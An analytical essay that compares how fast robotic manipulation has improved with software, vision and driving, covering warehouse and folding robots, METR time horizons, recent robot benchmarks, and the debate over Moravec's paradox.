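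Amazon still expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, so it evidently finds some of them worthwhile, but others have failed. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, after about a year of development. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. Amazon then described Blue Jay as a prototype, which TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* says it had not made clear at the launch.

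### Boxes, towels and medicines

Boston Dynamics' Stretch better fits the production grade. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor, apparently faster than people do, and companies such as Gap use it in their warehouses. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. However, an employee has to bring it to each container, and cardboard boxes are a much easier test than Amazon's shelves. Rivière and Denain also don't report how often Stretch fails.

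The American start-up DYNA Robotics has the most evidence on handling cloth. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. Rivière and Denain also give its speed as roughly 60% of a person's. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the robot finished a napkin about every 100 seconds, and at 60% of human speed that would mean a person needs a full minute to fold one.

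The 60% figure may cover only the folding movements, and leave out pauses and the time spent fetching the next napkin. If a person takes 15 seconds to fold a napkin, a robot at 60% of that speed would take 25 seconds. At about 35 napkins an hour, it would have spent only about a quarter of the day folding. Alternatively, the 60% may come from a different test. The hourly rate is the useful figure for anyone running a laundry.

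DYNA later worked faster, folding more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients, 99% of them to an acceptable quality. A single robot working day and night would have had to fold one every 39 seconds, so either the robots had become much quicker or DYNA was using several. However, towels and napkins are uniform and flat, and nobody had yet deployed a robot commercially to fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

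In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf and put them in a chute for delivery workers, handling one item about every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Its staff had to train the robot on every new product, which took only five minutes. Vulcan has to handle new products without this training because Amazon adds them continually.

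### Why picking came before cooking

A warehouse can give its robots the easy cases. With 32 waiting items and up to 52 compartments, the Vulcan storing robot can choose from as many as 1,664 pairings of item and compartment, and any item that doesn't fit can wait for another shelf. A household robot doesn't have this choice when it has to wash a particular pan.

Picking is also a short job, and a person can take over when the robot fails. Cooking involves many steps, and a mistake can ruin the meal. If a robot carried out each of 20 steps as reliably as Vulcan extracts an item, and could not recover from errors, it would finish about 15% of its meals.

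Cooking robots have demonstrated only some of the steps in preparing a meal. Zippy, a pair of robotic arms that professional chefs use, can grill meat, but in its demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Apart from specialised machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad by February 2026. Furniture assembly was no more advanced. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could hold shelf planks in position, but it handled only one type of plank, with specially made handles, and a person drove all the screws.

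Robots were closer to being able to clean a kitchen. A humanoid from the company Figure could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, although it did not handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots could wipe counters and put things away. No robot had combined these skills to clean a whole kitchen.

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses mainly because every home is different and keeps changing, whereas a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots. A shortage of customers doesn't explain the difference, since people already spend about $10 billion a year on robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a $20,000 robot that could reliably fold laundry and clean. Speed is a smaller obstacle because a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

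Most robots in commercial use are still narrow systems with specialised hardware. Vulcan's storing robot, for example, depends on learned vision, but engineers designed its basic movements. Its success is better evidence of progress in vision than in general manipulation.

### Why moving around is more forgiving

Grasping a glass takes more precision than crossing a room, where a robot can be 10 cm off course without consequences. Vulcan's cameras underestimated the free space in a compartment by 36 mm on average, and the error varied widely. An error of that size can make the robot misjudge whether a book fits on a shelf. When the robot used the plank to push the contents, the average error almost disappeared, though individual estimates were still often off by about 3 cm.

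Moving around also involves fewer unpredictable contacts than handling objects. A floor stays much the same when a robot rolls over it, while a bag of crisps changes shape in the gripper, so engineers can simulate driving more accurately than handling. In 2025, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, a category that excludes industrial arms, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The largest group, 117,000, was for transport and logistics.

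Navigation errors are harder to recover from at high speed. Delivery robots travel at about 7 km/h and can usually stop when something goes wrong, although they sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. A car on a busy street can't always stop safely.

### What long use reveals

Some faults appear only after months of work. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, found that a few of its robots fell over when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up. Thousands of steps had flexed a circuit board in the leg until crouching disconnected a cable, a fault that a test of 50 attempts would not have revealed.

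Companies can also measure small improvements by running robots at scale. Robin, an Amazon arm that picks parcels from a pile, succeeded 92.28% of the time when it used a hand-written rule to choose its grip and 93.73% when it used a learned one. Amazon tested each method on about 1.16 million picks, so the confidence interval for the improvement is narrow, from about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Laboratory trials are far too small to detect such a small difference.

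Long-term use can also reveal effects on workers. A study of Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019 found 40% fewer severe injuries at sites with robots but 77% more minor ones, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. The researchers suggested that a faster pace of work might have caused the increase. Because the study compared different warehouses, other differences between them may have contributed.

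Company records have weaknesses that a good laboratory trial avoids. Amazon builds and buys the robots, chooses the items they receive and publishes the results. It says that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of its products, but that figure doesn't measure how often Vulcan succeeds with them. The choice of site also affects the results. In one test at a single workstation, the storing robot averaged 308 items an hour, 37% more than the robots' average for March 2025, although the method for choosing items was the same.

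Human helpers can make robots look more independent than they are. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but people had to take control remotely in many unusual situations. In a laboratory, researchers can record every intervention and give two robots exactly the same objects.

Even trials in a real factory may resemble laboratory tests. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that used a vision-language-action model to move bags from a bin into a box. It sometimes grabbed several bags at once or left one sticking out. The researchers removed the bag after every attempt, so a failed attempt could not interfere with the next, as it might have on a working production line.

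### From demonstration to service

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a service. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and the president of Lyft predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

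None of this happened on time. In September 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, ran driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, at least in the areas where they operate. Rare and confusing situations, legal opposition, and the work of buying and maintaining a fleet slowed progress.

Two kinds of manipulation have also taken a long time to reach customers:

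| Task | Early demonstration | Commercial use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Desert race, 2005 | Taxis in 11 cities, 2026 | 21 years |
| Picking from crowded shelves | First Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 | First Vulcan picking trial, 2024 | 9 years |
| Folding towels | Berkeley's PR2, 2010 | DYNA's laundry clients, by early 2026 | About 15 years |

These delays are approximate because both dates are debatable. The 2005 race had no ordinary traffic, and Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, described that challenge's task as simplified. The contests used tens of different items, whereas a single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million. The delays still fit the experience of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed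 robot in under ten years.

Newer methods may shorten the wait, since a robot that needs one demonstration is cheaper to install than one that needs hundreds. A folding robot is also less likely than a car to kill someone. But reducing training doesn't prevent worn cables or overheating. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for only five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten minutes, according to an analyst quoted in Understanding AI.

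The next test will be in homes. 1X offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000 or $500 a month, and planned to put robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expects such early deployments to be limited and some to rely heavily on teleoperation. 1X made Neo light and flexible to reduce injuries if it falls, but excluded families with young children from its first home tests.

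## How fast each ability has improved

Picking and folding robots took nine years or more to get from early demonstrations to commercial use. Manipulation may improve more slowly than vision and language, or it may improve as quickly but have started later. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. For example, one ability might score 50 times higher than another on some scale. If both double every four months, the ratio stays at 50, and the weaker ability reaches any given level about two years after the stronger one. If the stronger one doubles every four months but the weaker one only every 20, the ratio grows to about 200,000 in five years.

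Researchers need a scale that covers both abilities to tell whether one is behind because it started improving later or because it has improved more slowly. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

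1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a task that takes a person time *t* and a model with horizon *h*, the curve is:

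odds of success = *e*^(β × log₂(*h*/*t*))

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its average in METR's original tests was about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds. A model with a horizon of one hour would then do as follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
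|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This model has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) only on tasks that take people about 12 minutes, so its one-hour horizon doesn't mean it can dependably do hour-long tasks. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

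An average success rate of 50% can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Software, computer use and driving

In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other abilities, mostly using published benchmark scores. Many benchmarks gave only an overall percentage. For these, METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score, so the individual estimates are rough.

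Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Computer use therefore looked like a late starter. Doubling every four months, it would improve by a factor of 50 in a little under two years. Driving looked slow. At its rate of 0.6 doublings a year, an ability that starts at one minute would reach eight minutes in five years. At METR's original estimate for software, a doubling every seven months, it would reach about 380 minutes, or more than six hours, in the same time.

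Models that used computers often planned the right steps but carried them out inaccurately, a weakness that also affects robots. In a study of 550 failed attempts at OSWorld, the main benchmark for computer use, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Models have since improved a great deal at computer use. At the time of Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, the best systems completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with about 73% for people, who typically took 112 seconds per task. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version.

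Under METR's formula, that 75% success rate would imply a horizon of roughly nine minutes if every task had the typical length, which is about two and a half minutes after METR's allowance for human failures. The longest horizon on software tasks at the time was about 12 hours, or 80 times as long. Computer use was still behind software, but had apparently improved at about the same rate.

### Newer estimates for software

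The software trend has become steeper. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimates depend on which tasks are included. For models released since 2023, the old suite had given 165 days instead of 131. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

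Models then started to become too capable for the suite to measure precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Five years at that rate would multiply horizons by about 100,000. The five-year forecast has gone from a 380-fold increase to a 100,000-fold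 increase in less than two years, so it is a poor basis for planning, although software horizons are growing much faster than Tesla's driving horizon by every estimate.

Language models may also be speeding up their own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Robot developers can use the same models to write code, but they still have to wait for physical trials.

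### Error rates and efficiency in vision and language

Time horizons don't suit vision. METR tried using the length of a video as the length of a task, but length hardly affected difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81.7% on videos under two minutes to 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can also skip through a long video, so its length doesn't measure how long the task takes them.

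Another measure of progress is how long an error rate takes to halve. If it falls from *a* to *b* in *m* months, the halving time is *m* / log₂(*a*/*b*). ImageNet error fell from 15.3% with AlexNet in 2012 to 3.57% with ResNet in 2015. That took about 36 months, which gives a halving time of about 17 months. On the SuperGLUE language test, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from about 30 points to 10 in less than 20 months, a halving time of about 13 months.

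Another measure of progress is how long systems took to reach a human-level score after a benchmark's launch. On ImageNet's annual contest, which began in 2010, they took five years by the usual estimate of human accuracy and about ten by the fairer comparison of 2020. They took less than two years on both SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading test from 2016. Two systems passed the human score for exact answers on SQuAD in January 2018.

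These times don't show that language improved faster than vision, because researchers built SuperGLUE when language models were already improving quickly, whereas they built ImageNet before deep learning had become the dominant method in vision. Passing the human score can also mean very little. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models exceeded human performance on a reading test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

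*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older method's score. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so the computing needed had halved about every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later used a statistical model of many vision systems and estimated that it halved every nine months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of eight months, with a range of 5 to 14.

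The gap between the two vision estimates is larger than the gap between the later one and the language estimate, so there is no good evidence that methods improved faster in language than in vision. Nobody has a comparable estimate for manipulation, because making one would require a task that researchers had tested in the same way for years.

### Manipulation has no common series

There is no long, shared series of measurements for robotic manipulation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that robotics has nothing like METR's time horizon. Most robot benchmarks have only tens of tasks because physical trials are slow. For example, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. The leading American companies also submit few of their models to independent tests.

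In the robot picking contests that Amazon started in 2015, the winner picked about 30 items an hour in the first year and about 100 in the second. The contests do not provide a long, consistent record of progress, because the organisers changed the tasks each year and the contests ended in 2017.

In 2010 the PR2 robot took almost 25 minutes to fold a towel. In 2022 Yahav Avigal and colleagues at Berkeley reported a robot that folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. DYNA's robot later averaged about 100 seconds per napkin. That is about 15 times faster than the PR2's towel folding, or one doubling of speed roughly every four years.

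Progress looks very slow in this comparison, which mixes towels, shirts and napkins. The comparison also measures speed, which can't keep doubling because a robot arm that moves too fast would throw the cloth off the table. The most useful improvement, which the comparison leaves out, is that newer robots can fold more kinds of cloth with less programming.

Shorter series give a different picture. Google tested its 2016 and 2018 grasping methods under the same conditions. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, compares success in simulation over several years, and ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026) gives its figures. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* compares three models on SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer. The formula used for ImageNet gives these halving times:

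| Test | Shortfall from 100% | Period | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 15.3% to 3.57% | 2012–2015 | 17 months |
| SuperGLUE | About 30% to 10% | 2019–2021 | 13 months |
| Google's grasping test | 22% to 4% | 2016–2018 | 10 months |
| AI Index, simulated robot tasks | 52% to 10.6% | 2022 to 2025 or 2026 | 16–21 months |
| SIMPLER | About 60% to 14% | 2024–2026 | 11 months |

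On a fixed test, robots have improved about as fast as image classifiers and language models did. This suggests that robots started improving later rather than more slowly, but the evidence is thin. Google's robots could lift any object rather than a specified one, and the last two rows come from simulation. Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter, chose the three models it compared, and a weak starting model makes progress look faster.

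A robot's progress on one test is also a poor guide to its progress on others. The same AI Index report put robots' success at household tasks at about 12%. Understanding Robots finds that language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, because their developers mostly work towards the same goals, such as better coding. Robot companies, by contrast, often train a model for one job, so the range of tasks that one robot can do may be growing much more slowly than its success rate on any single task. No benchmark has measured that range for long enough to show a trend.

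### Language models at the controls since July 2026

The closest thing to a shared series of results for robotic manipulation began in the summer of 2026. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine general models could control the same pair of real robot arms. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt, and received partial credit for each stage it reached.

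Among the models that set records between July and October, the average score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%. The best model released in July completed 12.4 stages per hour, and the best in early September completed 54.4.

The 54-day doubling time is not directly comparable with software's 3.6 months, because it tracks a percentage score and software's figure tracks a time horizon. A time horizon has no upper limit, but a score of 48.4% can double only once more. The scores also cover only four months, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the competing models, graded the attempts.

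The improvement was real and had identifiable causes. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts to grasp an object, compared with 32% to 39% for several later models. The models also differed in how they handled bowls, whose walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held one. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they had already gripped. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in at most 25%.

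Some of the remaining failures came from the test's set-up. None of the models stood more than one bottle upright in any attempt at the bottle task. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a later experiment with modified control software, which let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, compared with five out of ten using the original controls, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, although the model had not changed. Comparisons of robots over time would therefore have to keep the control software the same to avoid crediting the model with improvements that came from the software.

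In October 2026, NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT released LADDER, a test of how many actions a robot can perform in a row. The best models succeeded in about a third of tasks with eight to ten actions, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If each action is equally likely to succeed, a one-third success rate over nine actions implies a success rate of about 88.5% per action and a 50% chance of completing roughly six in a row. Repeating the test every year would track something like a time horizon for manipulation, measured in actions instead of minutes.

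### Whether the comparisons are fair

METR acknowledges that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months, which would make every ability in its comparison appear to improve faster than average. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which helps developers train models on similar ones. METR's November update tried to correct for this with tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

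Company data suggest that the difference between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take several times as long as someone who knows it well. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, software's lead over physical skills will grow more slowly than METR's figures imply.

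The choice of tasks can even decide which model ranks first on a robot benchmark. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models designed for robots. Understanding Robots found that GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on tasks that needed precise movement. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

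How long a task takes people is a questionable measure of its difficulty outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test of computer use, compared this time with how often AI agents fail. Agents found 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours hard, but also 44.4% of those that take less than 30 minutes, because these shorter tasks involved a lot of looking and clicking. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that physical tasks may need a different measure too.

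The time a person needs for a task is probably an even worse measure of difficulty for robotic manipulation. Turning a key takes a person two seconds and wiping a counter takes a minute, but turning the key requires far more precision from a robot. A time horizon in minutes would rank wiping the counter as the harder task. Counting actions, as LADDER does, captures how errors build up, but it treats delicate and crude actions as equal.

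Driving is a doubtful substitute for manipulation, and METR's figure for driving also has problems. METR took the average distance between *disengagements*, when a driver has to take over, from surveys and apps that Tesla owners use. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, a car has a 50% chance of driving for ln 2, or about 0.69, times the average interval without a disengagement, so an average of 60 minutes gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the intervals. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation.

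A driving horizon also rises only when failures become rarer. Most manipulation research is at an earlier stage, where robots are learning to do a task at all and success rates can rise quickly from a low start. Carmakers may have made similarly fast progress before owners began recording disengagements.

Humanoid robots' running has improved much faster than Tesla's driving. Understanding AI reports that the best 100-metre time at the humanoid games in Beijing fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026. Slow progress in one physical skill therefore doesn't imply slow progress in all of them, though neither running nor driving is a good guide to manipulation.

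## The evolutionary explanation and whether it predicts anything

Computers could play strong chess decades before a robot could fold a towel. The best-known explanation comes from Hans Moravec, the roboticist who programmed the Stanford Cart to find its way around chairs. He argued that human eyes and hands are the product of far more evolution than the human ability to play chess.

### Moravec's argument

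In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Other researchers had already noticed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes the phrase "easy things are hard" to Marvin Minsky. Allen Newell, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, called the idea a myth in a 1983 history of the field.

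Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Some creators of reasoning programs seemed to suspect that roboticists were simply less able, Moravec writes in a passage of *Mind Children* that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reproduces. He thought that the roboticists had the harder problem, for these reasons:

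1. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection made the brain very efficient at both.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so the brain still does it badly.
3. A machine that sees or moves therefore has to match an excellent design, while a machine that reasons only has to match a poor one.
4. People overlook this because nearly everyone sees and moves well, which makes these skills look easy.

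The brain can be very poor at newer abilities such as arithmetic. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π after calculating by hand for several years, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989. Moravec estimated in 1991 that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

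*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) extends the evolutionary explanation in *Mind Children* from machines to people, arguing that human intelligence is less general than it seems. On this view, people adapt well only within the range of tasks that mattered to their ancestors, and chess feels hard because it is outside that range.

### How much computing the brain does

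Moravec wanted to know how far computers were from matching the brain. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its circuits better than those of the rest of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
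2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The result also depends on how Moravec measured size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he got 10¹³ for *Mind Children* by comparing numbers of neurons, and later got 10¹⁴ by comparing volumes. In the 1970s he had counted switching operations instead and got 10¹².

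All three estimates far exceeded the speed of computers at the time. Until around 1990, the computers available for robotics research ran at about a million instructions a second, so they would have needed about 17 minutes to do one second of the retina's processing.

These figures turned the evolutionary argument into a prediction that machine perception would improve once computing became cheap enough. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that computers were already fast enough and that the field instead needed several major theoretical breakthroughs.

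The history of computer vision supports both men. AlexNet depended on fast graphics processors, as Moravec would have expected, but ResNet's shortcuts improved accuracy with almost no extra computing. Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second by about 2030, and a $1,600 graphics card came close in 2022, at about 8 × 10¹³. Robots still could not handle objects as skillfully as a small child, so they must have lacked more than computing speed.

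### Erdil's revision

The evolutionary age of a skill alone is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, uses this example to argue that Moravec's explanation is incomplete. Erdil keeps the evolutionary idea but changes the account of what evolution produced.

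He starts by comparing the brain's storage needs with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If recording each one's strength takes one byte, the total is 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is much too small to contain these strengths. It can specify only the brain's general layout, some instincts and the way it learns. Experience has to set most of the connections, as training sets the weights of a neural network.

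Erdil gives the size of the genome as 400 megabytes, which is too low. DNA has four letters, so each base pair takes two bits, and 3 billion pairs take 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because the list of connections would still be more than 100,000 times too large to fit in the genome. He also says that one person's genome compresses to about 4 megabytes, but that figure measures how one person differs from another, so it doesn't show how much information it takes to build a brain.

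A small genome can produce a lot of built-in skill, because a short rule can set many connections. Similarly, a convolutional network can apply the same four weights across a whole picture. A foal can stand within about an hour of birth, too soon to have learned much from experience. So the storage argument rules out a genome that lists every connection, but it doesn't show that animals learn most of what they can do.

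Erdil then estimates how much computing a person's learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second

A person has lived about a billion (10⁹) seconds by age 30, so the total is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6*ND* formula, so a language model was already within this range in 2020.

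Moravec compared machines with a one-year-old, who has lived for about 32 million seconds. On Erdil's figures, that child's brain has done between 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²³ operations, no more than GPT-3's training took. If the estimate is even roughly right, a lack of computing power for training can't explain why a small child's skills were so hard to give to machines.

Erdil concludes that the brain must have better learning methods for some tasks, since leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a person and far more data. He expects the brain's advantage to be greatest for skills that are old and have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little benefit when other members of the species communicate badly. Research and programming are too new for natural selection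 to have improved them much.

His theory therefore predicts that machines will master a task early if evolution has done little to improve people at it and training data is plentiful. Language meets both conditions, which would explain why fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots.

Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has improved a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much better the best people are than the average after equal training. Natural selection tends to remove differences in abilities that matter greatly for survival. Nearly everyone can walk, but the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. A large difference should therefore mean that machines will master the task sooner.

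A reader, Stuart Buck, objected that few people could become Olympic gymnasts however much they trained. Another reader replied that walking and running are ancient skills but gymnastics isn't. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary person could walk the distance in nine, 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to a champion.

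The marathon comparison is unfair because the walker only has to finish, while the chess player has to win. The substitute, the spread of human ability, also conflicts with Erdil's own forecasts. Surgeons and violinists differ greatly in skill, which suggests that their work will be automated early, but it requires fine movement, and Erdil expects surgery to be automated late. He treats the spread of human ability as only one signal among several.

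Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, used the brain estimates to forecast when AI would reach human level. He assumed that discovering learning methods as good as the brain's would take more computing than people had already used, which was up to 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for the whole of evolution. If every power of ten between these is equally likely and the total computing people have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true chance was higher because people can search more efficiently than evolution. The 20% comes almost entirely from the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, for which there is no direct evidence.

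### Whether the paradox comes from the choice of tasks

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that there may be nothing for evolution to explain. Testing the paradox would require measuring how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines, and nobody has done this. People who repeat the paradox use examples that AI researchers find interesting, and these are mostly tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, rather than tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

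Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, attract little attention because programmers solve them every day. Tasks that are hard for both also get little serious work, because there is almost no progress to report. Narayanan's examples include predicting share prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts.

The remaining tasks are hard for either people or machines, but not both. Football is hard for machines, but people play it easily, so researchers know that a solution exists and want to find it. Companies invest heavily in web search because machines can easily do it for people, who find it hard.

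Invented numbers show how much this selection can matter. Suppose that there are 1,000 tasks, and that researchers discuss all the tasks that are hard for one side only but just a tenth of the others:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 400 tasks, 40 discussed | 100 tasks, 100 discussed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, 100 discussed | 400 tasks, 40 discussed |

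Across all 1,000 tasks, 80% of those that are easy for people are also easy for machines, compared with only 20% of those that are hard for people. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is +0.6. Among the 280 tasks that researchers discuss, only 29% of those that are easy for people are easy for machines, compared with 71% of those that are hard for people, and the correlation is −0.43. Anyone who knew only the discussed tasks would believe in Moravec's paradox, although the opposite is true of the full 1,000.

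Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs that Moravec praised worked only in closed domains with complete rules. In law or medicine, reasoning needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the hard abilities. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning can't work without the older abilities and isn't a separate skill. He suggests that machines do well at chess because they get immediate feedback on millions of attempts, which nobody can provide for legal arguments.

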